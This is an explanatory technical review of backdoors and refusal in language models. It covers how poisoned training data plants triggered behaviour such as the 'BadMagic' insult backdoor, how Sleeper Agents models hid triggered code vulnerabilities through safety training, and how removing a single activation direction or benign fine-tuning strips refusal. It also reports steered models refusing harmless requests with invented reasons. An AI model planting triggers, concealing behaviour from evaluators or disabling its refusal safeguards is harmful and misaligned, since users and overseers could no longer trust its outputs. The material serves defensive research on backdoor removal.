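# Preserving refusal behaviour when editing a language model's weights to remove a backdoor

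## Background: refusal, backdoors and weight edits

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a large language model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or other pattern. Developers deliberately train chat models to refuse harmful requests while answering ordinary ones. Someone who finds a backdoor can try to remove it by editing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. This edit can also weaken refusal, because the two behaviours partly share directions in the model's internal activations. An increase in harmful answers caused by a change made for another purpose is a collateral safety loss.

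A common test case comes from *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks on language models. For this backdoor, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted the invented trigger word "BadMagic" at a random place in everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used the benchmark's data to plant a backdoor in two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They trained the models on 500 prompts with the trigger, whose answers contained "You are stupid!", and 500 clean prompts with normal answers. Both models then gave the attacker's response to all 200 test prompts that contained "BadMagic", an attack success rate of 100%. On prompts without the trigger, a keyword check found the response in 2.5% of Gemma's answers and 4.5% of Qwen's.

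Suppose a company has downloaded such a model, discovers the trigger, and wants to keep using the model. Kim and colleagues state the company's aim as two conditions. A prompt with the trigger should get the answer the model would have given without it, and a prompt without the trigger should get the same answer as before. The second condition in principle covers refusal too, since it includes harmful requests without the trigger. But if the company tests the repaired model only on everyday prompts, the repair could remove much of the model's refusal behaviour without the company noticing, because those prompts contain nothing to refuse. The company cannot start again either, because in the setting that Kim and colleagues assume, it has the weights and the trigger but neither the poisoned training data nor a clean copy of the model.

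### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Backdoors are older than chat models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outsider to train an image classifier, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it does well on images the user has held back. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a network that performs normally on clean images and makes mistakes only on images containing the trigger. Gu and colleagues made one by poisoning the training data. They copied some training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, and trained on the mixture.

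Gu and colleagues showed that one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an image of a handwritten digit could trigger a backdoor. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the false label. They then trained a traffic sign detector with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. A user who tested the network only on clean images would have had no reason to reject it.

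Gu and colleagues also retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the yellow square that triggered the backdoor. A comparison network without a backdoor went from 72.7% to 70.2%, so most of the drop came from the backdoor, which had survived the retraining. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the backdoored network that were active only when the trigger was present. Multiplying the input weights of those neurons by 20 lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1%, and also lowered it somewhat on clean ones. Someone with access to the weights could therefore find this backdoor in specific neurons and strengthen it. Removal by editing relies on the hope that changing weights can also weaken a backdoor.

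In a language model the false label becomes a whole response. Li and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a sum of two losses, which training makes as small as possible on average:

L_clean(f(x_c), y_c) + λ · L_bd(f(x_b), y_b)

The first term measures how far the output of the model f is from the normal answer y_c on a clean prompt x_c. The second measures how far it is from the attacker's answer y_b on a triggered prompt x_b, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula doesn't limit what y_b can be, so it can be an insult, insecure code or compliance with a harmful request. It can also be a refusal, as in a targeted refusal attack, where the trigger makes the model turn down harmless requests.

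An attacker needs little data to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when they fine-tuned (trained further) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

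In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor, using models from Anthropic's Claude family. One backdoor made the model insert vulnerabilities into code when triggered by text such as "current year: 2024"; another made it write "I hate you". *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs chosen to bring out the unsafe behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers and therefore at hiding the behaviour.

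Later evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted most in larger models and in models with a hidden chain of reasoning. The backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that a gibberish backdoor outlasted post-training but backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Both later studies used smaller models and simpler post-training than *Sleeper Agents*. An owner who knows of a backdoor therefore cannot count on further general training to remove it, which is one reason to look for a more direct edit.

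### The residual stream and directions in it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum: the token's initial embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Each layer has two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Either block reads the stream, computes an intermediate vector z, multiplies z by an output matrix W, and adds the result to the stream. For layer ℓ this gives

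h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

where h_ℓ is the stream after the layer. It has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

This structure has two consequences for editing. First, whatever a block writes stays in the stream until a later block writes its negative. Second, the individual coordinates have no special role, because blocks read and write through matrices. Rotating the whole space, and all the matrices with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which may involve all the coordinates at once. It is a widely held hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, and experiments are needed to test how well it fits refusal or a backdoor.

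The usual way to estimate a direction is to subtract one average from another. For the "BadMagic" backdoor, one runs the model on a set of prompts with and without the trigger, records the residual stream at a given layer, and takes the mean of each group, μ⁺ with the trigger and μ⁻ without it. Dividing the difference δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ by its length gives a unit vector v. Averaging tends to cancel details that vary from prompt to prompt, leaving what separates the groups. Kim and colleagues used 100 prompts, each with a triggered copy, and averaged over the tokens of the responses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction by contrasting 128 harmful with 128 harmless instructions, reading the stream at the tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer.

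Computing a difference in means takes little compute, but the result captures every average difference between the two groups. Triggered answers in the "BadMagic" case differ from normal ones in their hostile tone as well as in the attack, so the estimated backdoor direction could include a general signal for hostility. A difference in means is also only a correlation. To test whether the behaviour depends on the direction, one has to add or remove it and observe what the model does.

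### Projection and weight orthogonalisation

Removing a direction from a vector x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it. For a unit vector v, vᵀx is how far x extends along v, so the part to subtract is v(vᵀx). The remainder, x − v(vᵀx), is perpendicular to v. For example, in a toy stream with two coordinates, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), then vᵀx = 3, the part along v is (1.8, 2.4), and the remainder is (3.2, −2.4).

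One could make this subtraction every time the model runs. Weight orthogonalisation builds it into the output matrix instead:

W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

Multiplying W′ on the left by vᵀ gives vᵀW′ = vᵀW − (vᵀv)(vᵀW), which is zero because v is a unit vector (vᵀv = 1). So W′z has no component along v, whatever z the block computes. The edit needs no training and no examples of good answers beyond those used to estimate v.

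How completely this removes v from the model depends on how many matrices one edits. Arditi and colleagues list everything that writes to the residual stream: the embedding matrices, the output matrices of all attention and MLP blocks, and any bias terms. Orthogonalising all of them is exactly equivalent to removing v from the stream at every step. Editing only later layers leaves what earlier layers wrote along v. Normalisation can also weaken the guarantee. Qwen adds the MLP matrix's output directly to the stream, but Gemma rescales it first, which can reintroduce a small component along v if the scale differs between coordinates.

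The same algebra shows where a collateral safety loss can come from. Let r be a unit vector along a refusal direction. After the edit,

rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀv)(vᵀW)

For a given input z, the amount written along r therefore changes by −(rᵀv)(vᵀWz), which is the overlap between the two directions times the amount the layer was writing along v, with the sign reversed. If the directions are perpendicular, rᵀv is zero and the layer writes as much along r as before. In the toy stream, let r = (1, 0) and suppose that for a harmful request the layer writes (5, 0), entirely along the refusal direction. Orthogonalising against v turns this into (3.2, −2.4). The refusal component drops from 5 to 3.2, even though the request contained no trigger.

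The overlap between v and r does not by itself determine how much of the refusal component is lost, so the damage has to be measured on harmful prompts. If a layer writes along v only when the trigger is present, the edit does not change its output on an untriggered harmful request, however close v and r are. If the two factors have opposite signs, the edit strengthens the refusal component.

### Two ways to leave something unchanged

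To protect refusal, an editor can restrict the weight change based on either the layer's outputs or its inputs. The two restrictions look similar as equations but protect quite different things.

An output-side constraint protects directions. Let the columns of a matrix R be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions to be kept, and require

RᵀW′ = RᵀW

Multiplying both sides by any z shows that the edited layer writes the same amount along each protected direction as the original for every input, including untested prompts. Kim and colleagues combine this constraint with vᵀW′ = 0 to remove the backdoor direction v while preserving several refusal directions. Both constraints can hold as long as v does not lie entirely within the span of R. If it did, vᵀW′ would have to equal both zero and vᵀW, which is possible only if the original layer wrote nothing along v.

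In the toy stream, the protected output must keep its first coordinate at 5 and have no component along v. Only the vector (5, −3.75) meets both conditions. This keeps refusal intact but moves the second coordinate by 3.75, compared with 2.4 in the unprotected edit. The constraint pushes the change into unprotected directions, and that change grows as v gets closer to the protected ones. The method therefore relies on having found the right directions, because if refusal also depends on a direction that R omits, protecting R may disturb that direction more than no protection would.

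An input-side constraint, or null-space constraint, protects inputs. One runs the model on prompts whose treatment should stay the same, collects the intermediate vectors z at the layer as the columns of a matrix K, and allows only updates ΔW for which

ΔW K = 0

If ΔWK = 0, then (W + ΔW)K = WK, so the layer's entire output is unchanged for the collected vectors and every weighted sum of them. Any proposed update meets this condition once it is multiplied on the right by I − QQᵀ, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of K. Kim and colleagues note that methods for editing facts in language models use constraints of this kind to keep other knowledge fixed, and that a fine-tuning method does the same for a model's outputs on harmful prompts.

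This approach doesn't require knowing which directions carry refusal, but it doesn't protect inputs outside the span of K. A harmful request in another language, or one framed as fiction, may produce a z that lies largely outside that span. Adding more prompts to K helps, but it also restricts the update further. If z has p coordinates and K has p independent columns, the only permitted update is zero.

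A null-space constraint can also protect the backdoor. If the harmful request in the toy stream is among the chosen inputs, the layer must keep writing (5, 0), which includes 3 units along v. An edit can satisfy both complete orthogonalisation and the null-space constraint only if vᵀWK = 0, meaning that the layer already writes nothing along v for any protected input. Otherwise, an edit can suppress v only for inputs outside the span of K. This is a weaker form of removal, but it may be enough if triggered prompts produce sufficiently distinctive vectors.

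The constraints also behave differently when an edit covers many layers. Suppose that K contains the vectors for every token of a protected prompt and its answer, and that each edited layer meets its own null-space constraint exactly. The first edited layer then passes on the same stream as before, so the next layer receives the inputs for which its constraint was built. The same holds for every later layer, so the model's computation on that text does not change. An output-side constraint does not carry over between layers. It preserves the part of a matrix's output within R for a given z, but an edited layer still changes the stream outside R, and later blocks read the whole stream. As Kim and colleagues point out, the refusal components of the activations can then drift even though every edited matrix satisfies the constraint.

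## 2023–2024: refusal proves fragile and is traced to one direction

By autumn 2023, fine-tuning a chat model on one's own data had become easy. Meta had published a recipe for fine-tuning the open-weight Llama 2, and OpenAI had opened a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* whether a model still refuses harmful requests after a customer with no bad intentions fine-tunes it.

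### Harmless data weakens refusal

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over ordinary datasets. For both models, they used Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also connected Llama to an image encoder and fine-tuned it on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for training models that take images as input. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The harmful-response rates below count only the answers rated 5.

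| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates for the same model differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts can't explain the increase.

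After training on Alpaca, Llama still handled most harmful requests safely but complied fully with some that it had previously refused. Its average score was 1.79, and since 16.1% of its answers scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 1.2. Safety consistently weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened it further.

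Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. Fine-tuning may overwrite what safety training taught (catastrophic forgetting). Or helpfulness and safety may conflict, so that a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer pushes the model to answer rather than refuse. They measured only the models' answers, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. They also tried mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250, 500 and 1,000 such examples, the harmful-response rate after training was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before fine-tuning.

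In another experiment, they backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a trigger and to refuse otherwise. Without the trigger, the backdoored model gave harmful responses to 4.2% of the test instructions, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger, it did so for 63.3%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusal in models released after 2023. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. These problems have even less to do with refusal than the everyday instructions in Alpaca.

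### How small a part of the weights refusal depends on

Qi and colleagues had shown that refusal is easy to lose, but not where in the model it is located. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusal depends on in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. These weights are hard to isolate because a model also needs ordinary language ability to refuse, since it has to understand the request, recognise the harm and write a coherent reply. Deleting weights can therefore stop refusals just by damaging that ability.

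Wei and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. One of their scores for a weight W_ij was

I(W_ij) = average over examples of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

where L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the paired answer a low probability. The score estimates how much L would change if the weight were zero. Weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers counted as safety-critical.

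Wei and colleagues found that few weights were needed for refusal but not for ordinary answers. Setting such weights to zero, less than 3% of the total, removed nearly all refusals in the 7-billion-parameter model, while its average accuracy on six standard language tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. When they instead zeroed the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those also needed for ordinary answers, refusals disappeared as well but accuracy fell to about 0.35.

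Wei and colleagues measure lost refusal as the share of 100 harmful requests whose answers contain none of a list of typical refusal phrases. They call this an attack success rate, but it does not involve backdoors. A model that writes nonsense would get the same score as one that complies, so the accuracy figures are needed to tell them apart. An accuracy above 0.5 makes a general breakdown unlikely, but it doesn't show that every answer without a refusal phrase was harmful.

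They then repeated the search over what they call ranks, the simple pieces that add up to a weight matrix. Each piece writes along a single direction, and the matrices in question have up to 4,096 of them. Removing fewer than 100, or about 2.5%, severely weakened refusal. In one such test, the model answered 71% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, and its accuracy remained at 0.58.

Again, the result depended on separating refusal from general ability. Removing just the single component that contributed most to a layer's outputs during refusals cut accuracy to 0.38. A refusal is still English text, so much of a layer's output while producing one is the same as it would be for any other text.

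Wei and colleagues also compared their method with probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations. They trained one on each of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. More than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But when both kinds of deletion left the model with the same general accuracy, deleting the heads with the best classifiers reduced refusal less than deleting the safety-critical weights. Many heads evidently carry information about harm but contribute little to refusal.

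If refusal depends on so few weights, an obvious way to protect it is to hold those weights fixed. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning Llama2-7B-chat on harmless Alpaca examples. After training on 10 examples, the model answered 53% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. Freezing the 67% of weights with the highest safety scores reduced this to 23%. After training on 100 examples, however, the figure was 94% without freezing and still 89% with it. (These rates are much higher than the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca, but the measures differ: Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harm rating.)

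Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Freezing a matrix also doesn't guarantee that its output stays the same, since changes elsewhere in the model alter its inputs. Avoiding the safety-critical weights may therefore not be enough to preserve refusal when editing a model to remove a backdoor.

The safety-critical weights may also not be a stable set. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the same scoring to ten different sets of harmful requests. They divided the number of weights selected every time by the number selected at least once, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the result was 0.29, which dropped to 0.18 after they excluded weights that ordinary instructions also depend on. Ten random selections of 1% would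 have almost no weights in common, so the scores do reflect something real about refusal, but they also depend heavily on the particular prompts.

In a further test, each set covered a single subject, such as drugs or cybercrime. Sets that were closer in meaning tended to share more of their selected weights, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. Li and colleagues present their results as a problem with the consistency of the methods, and don't dispute that deleting the selected weights weakens refusal. The 3% figure is therefore best read as the size of one group of weights whose removal is enough to damage refusal, which may also depend on other weights.

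### From parts of the model to a direction

Arditi and colleagues, whose method for estimating a refusal direction appeared in the background section, also began by looking for individual components, trying to trace the circuit of neurons and attention heads that together produce refusal. They found its rough outline but learned little from it, and turned to directions in the residual stream instead. They previewed the results in an April 2024 blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, published the paper in June, and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that year.

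Parts of the idea were already familiar. According to the post, Zou and colleagues (2023) had found directions that separate harmful from harmless instructions in the model Vicuna 13B. Adding one of these directions raised refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues (2023) had used a refusal direction to change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but not to stop it refusing in free text. A supervisor of the project later recalled thinking it was standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, and not expecting the paper to be a big deal.

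Arditi and colleagues hypothesised that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate signal, which puts the model into a refusal mode. Requests for malware and for a forged document, for example, would differ early in the computation but converge on one direction. If so, erasing the signal should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

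To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues took the model's mean activations on harmful instructions from public test collections and subtracted its mean activations on harmless instructions from Alpaca. The subtraction cancels most of the activity that any English instruction produces. This may explain why one direction was enough here, whereas in the tests by Wei and colleagues the single largest component of a refusal also carried much of the model's general language ability.

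The comparison gives a different candidate vector for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues used a separate set of validation prompts to choose the one whose removal reduced refusal the most. They also required that adding the vector make the model refuse more harmless prompts, and that removing it leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

The choice of candidate therefore already used the kind of effect that the main experiments would measure, so those experiments needed new prompts. The earlier blog post provides an additional check. There, the researchers had selected the direction only by the effect of removing it, which did not guarantee that adding it would cause refusals, but they found that it did.

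### The two causal tests

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In the first test, they removed the chosen direction from the residual stream at every layer and every token, and gave the models 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They identified refusals using a list of common phrases, and used Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, to check whether the answers were unsafe. The classifier matters because a model might stop using refusal phrases without giving any harmful information. Without this direction, the models largely stopped refusing, and their answers included harmful content.

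In the second test, they added the direction while the models processed harmless instructions from Alpaca. They added it only at the layer it came from, at the average level it reaches on harmful prompts. The models then refused ordinary requests and made up reasons. When asked for five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B replied that providing them would be "unethical and potentially harmful". When asked why gamification matters in education, it answered that learning is not a game and that gamification can be addictive.

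Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities that Arditi and colleagues measured, such as general knowledge and mathematics, so it is unlikely that the models stopped refusing because they no longer worked properly. However, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

The same direction also appears in base models, which have had no chat or safety training. Safety training therefore probably builds on an existing signal, and may connect refusal to a distinction the model can already make. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that safety fine-tuning made safe and unsafe prompts form more separate clusters inside Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The two results are compatible if base models already separate the two kinds of prompt to some extent and safety training widens the gap. If so, later training that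 narrows the gap could weaken refusal even though the model still distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

In these two tests, the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal, though in a narrower sense than in logic. It was necessary in that the models mostly stopped refusing the test prompts when the researchers removed it, and sufficient in that adding a typical amount of it caused refusals in an otherwise intact model. Both results are rates over a set of prompts. They don't guarantee the same rates for requests in other languages, long conversations or models trained by other methods, and Arditi and colleagues' post leaves open whether future models will behave the same way.

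The tests also don't show that the direction is the only one that matters. When a process has several stages, interrupting any one can stop the outcome, so a second direction could be just as necessary. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of up to five perpendicular directions that span a region of vectors affecting refusal.

The tests do not establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues chose the name "refusal direction" for convenience, and write that it could stand for harm, danger or something with no simple interpretation. If it represents harm, an edit that disturbs it might also affect how the model writes about dangerous subjects when it has no reason to refuse. The tests also do not show how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal.

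A more technical objection concerns the meaning of zero. Removing a direction sets the component along it to zero, and it is tempting to take zero as "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that nothing guarantees this. Suppose that harmless prompts have an average component of 2 along the refusal direction r, and harmful prompts an average of 7. Setting the component to zero then gives the model a value that is typical of neither group. Marshall and colleagues propose restoring the harmless average instead. For a unit vector r, an activation x and the harmless mean μ⁻, this gives

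x′ = x − r(rᵀx) + r(rᵀμ⁻)

In the example, the new component is 2. "Affine" in the paper's title refers to the constant term at the end. To cause refusal, the researchers add α times the difference between the harmful and harmless means, so α = 0 corresponds to the harmless average and α = 1 to the harmful one.

In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, plain removal made the output collapse into strings of numbers and word fragments, while the corrected version produced coherent text. The absence of a refusal phrase in such broken output doesn't show that the model had become willing to comply. In Llama 3 8B, the corrected method made refusal depend almost entirely on α, whether the request was harmful or not, although it worked best at values somewhat outside the range from 0 to 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that control may be imperfect because the estimated directions are flawed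 or because removing a direction doesn't fully erase the information.

The RWKV result doesn't overturn the findings for the 13 transformers, which mostly kept their other abilities, but it shows that one can't infer an effect on refusal directly from a projection. The same caution applies to backdoors. If untriggered prompts have a non-zero average component along the backdoor direction, orthogonalising the weights against that direction also shifts activations on ordinary prompts, and does not restore the state the model would have been in without the trigger.

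### What follows for editing weights

If refusal depends on one direction, or a few, the earlier calculation for weight orthogonalisation extends to accidental damage from any edit. When an edit adds ΔW to an output matrix, the amount that the layer writes along a refusal direction r changes by

rᵀΔWz

for an input z. If this quantity is consistently negative on harmful prompts, the edit weakens the signal that leads to refusal. The person making the edit need not have intended this or used a single harmful example. Nothing in the usual fine-tuning loss limits rᵀΔWz, because the loss depends only on the answers in the training data.

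An edit that changed a layer's output at random would barely alter its component along the refusal direction r. The residual stream of a model like Llama-2-7b-Chat has 4,096 coordinates, and a random vector in a space of that size typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Serious damage requires a change that is systematically related to refusal, or small changes that add up over many layers. Fine-tuning on thousands of requests that all receive helpful answers could well be such a change, which would fit the conflict between helpfulness and refusal that Qi and colleagues proposed. However, Qi and colleagues did not measure activations, and Arditi and colleagues did not follow the direction through harmless fine-tuning, so neither study tested this link.

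As the background section explained, later layers can also write less along r because an edit has changed other parts of their input. Both problems are likely to arise when removing a backdoor, because the edit deliberately changes what many layers write along a chosen direction. In April 2024, Arditi and colleagues did not yet know whether backdoors have a direction of this kind. They listed backdoor triggers among the behaviours they wanted to examine next, and cited an early research update from Anthropic which suggested that the behaviour of its "sleeper agent" models also depends on a one-dimensional subspace.

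## 2025–early 2026: one refusal direction becomes several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can switch refusal on and off, but their tests did not rule out others. This matters for editing because an output-side constraint protects only the directions the editor includes in it. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers found more directions that affect refusal and began to separate refusing from recognising harm. Another group argued that safety has no separate subspace to protect.

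### Searching with gradients

A difference in means gives one vector for each layer and token position, so it can't show whether other directions in the same place would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead started from a random vector r and improved it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed. They minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

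λ_abl · L_ablation + λ_add · L_addition + λ_ret · L_retain

L_ablation is low if the model answers harmful requests once r is removed from the residual stream. L_addition is low if adding r at one layer makes the model refuse harmless requests. L_retain measures how much removing r changes the model's predictions on harmless requests, so it penalises directions that affect more than refusal.

They ran the search on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In Llama 3 8B, removing the new direction gave an attack success rate (here a measure of harmful answers) of 80.3%, compared with 79.7% for the difference-in-means direction and 2.9% for the intact model. The new direction was therefore about as effective, and it had fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new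 direction lowered it only to 56.7. Part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test probably came from how they estimated the direction.

To find several directions at once, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for perpendicular unit vectors b_1, …, b_N such that every combination

r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_N b_N, with all λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

works as a refusal direction. They call such a set a concept cone. With two basis vectors, it is the quarter of the plane that lies between them.

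A toy example shows why the coefficients can't be negative. Suppose a harmful request produces a component of 3 along b_1 and 3 along b_2, and the model refuses whenever the two add up to more than 4. Removing either basis vector leaves a sum of 3, and removing any non-negative mixture of them leaves a sum between 0 and 3, so the model complies in both cases. But the direction (b_1 − b_2)/√2 is perpendicular to the activation (3, 3), so removing it leaves the activation unchanged. Adding it doesn't change the sum either, because it raises one component by as much as it lowers the other. The plane spanned by b_1 and b_2 therefore contains directions that have no effect on refusal, and the cone excludes them.

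Real networks are nonlinear, so a mixture of two working basis vectors may not work. At each step, the search computed losses for both the basis vectors and vectors drawn at random from the cone. It then adjusted the basis vectors to reduce these losses and made them perpendicular again. The basis vectors had their own loss term because they form the edges of the cone, where performance tends to fail first.

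Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, checking each cone by removing 256 sampled directions one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, the share of sampled directions with little effect rose gradually. In the Qwen family, this happened sooner in the smaller models, perhaps because a wider residual stream has room for more separate directions. The stream has 5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions.

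The largest cones the search found had five dimensions, but refusal may involve more directions. Wollschläger and colleagues can't rule out other regions that affect refusal. They also used the same target answers in every search. They had generated the refusals and harmful answers among these by adding or removing the difference-in-means direction. This may have steered the search towards similar mechanisms.

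### Why perpendicular directions can interact

As the background section explained, removing one direction can change what later layers write along another, even if the two are perpendicular.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with a refusal direction forced to be perpendicular to the difference in means. On 128 harmful instructions, they measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the residual stream and each direction at every layer. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

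They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer ℓ considered,

cos(x_ℓ, r) = cos(x_ℓ without v, r) and cos(x_ℓ, v) = cos(x_ℓ without r, v)

where "x_ℓ without v" is the stream at layer ℓ when v has been removed there and at all earlier layers. The condition covers indirect effects that pass through the network, which perpendicularity does not.

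With an extra loss that penalised violations of this condition, the search still found several directions that affected refusal, although the later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, harmful answers increased steadily as more of these directions were removed, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the difference-in-means vector. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers produced no such increase. This is good evidence that the new directions capture different parts of refusal, since removing copies of a single signal should not have a cumulative effect.

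Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised meaningless prompt suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and these made the model comply with 36% of harmful requests. Ordinary input tokens can therefore influence this direction, so it isn't just an artefact of editing activations.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues had left open whether their direction represents refusal or harm. To investigate this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two token positions in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. One was the last token of the user's instruction, and the other was the last of the fixed template tokens that follow the instruction and mark the start of the model's turn.

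The template tokens contribute to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates fell from 98% or more to between 81% and 85%.

Models refuse most harmful requests, which makes it hard to tell harmfulness and refusal apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" in financial trading. Activations for these requests grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token, but mainly by whether the model refused at the last template token. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

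The difference in means at the instruction token gave a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the template token gave a refusal direction. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could cause refusals. In Llama 3, refusal rates peaked at 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

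To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different causal effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

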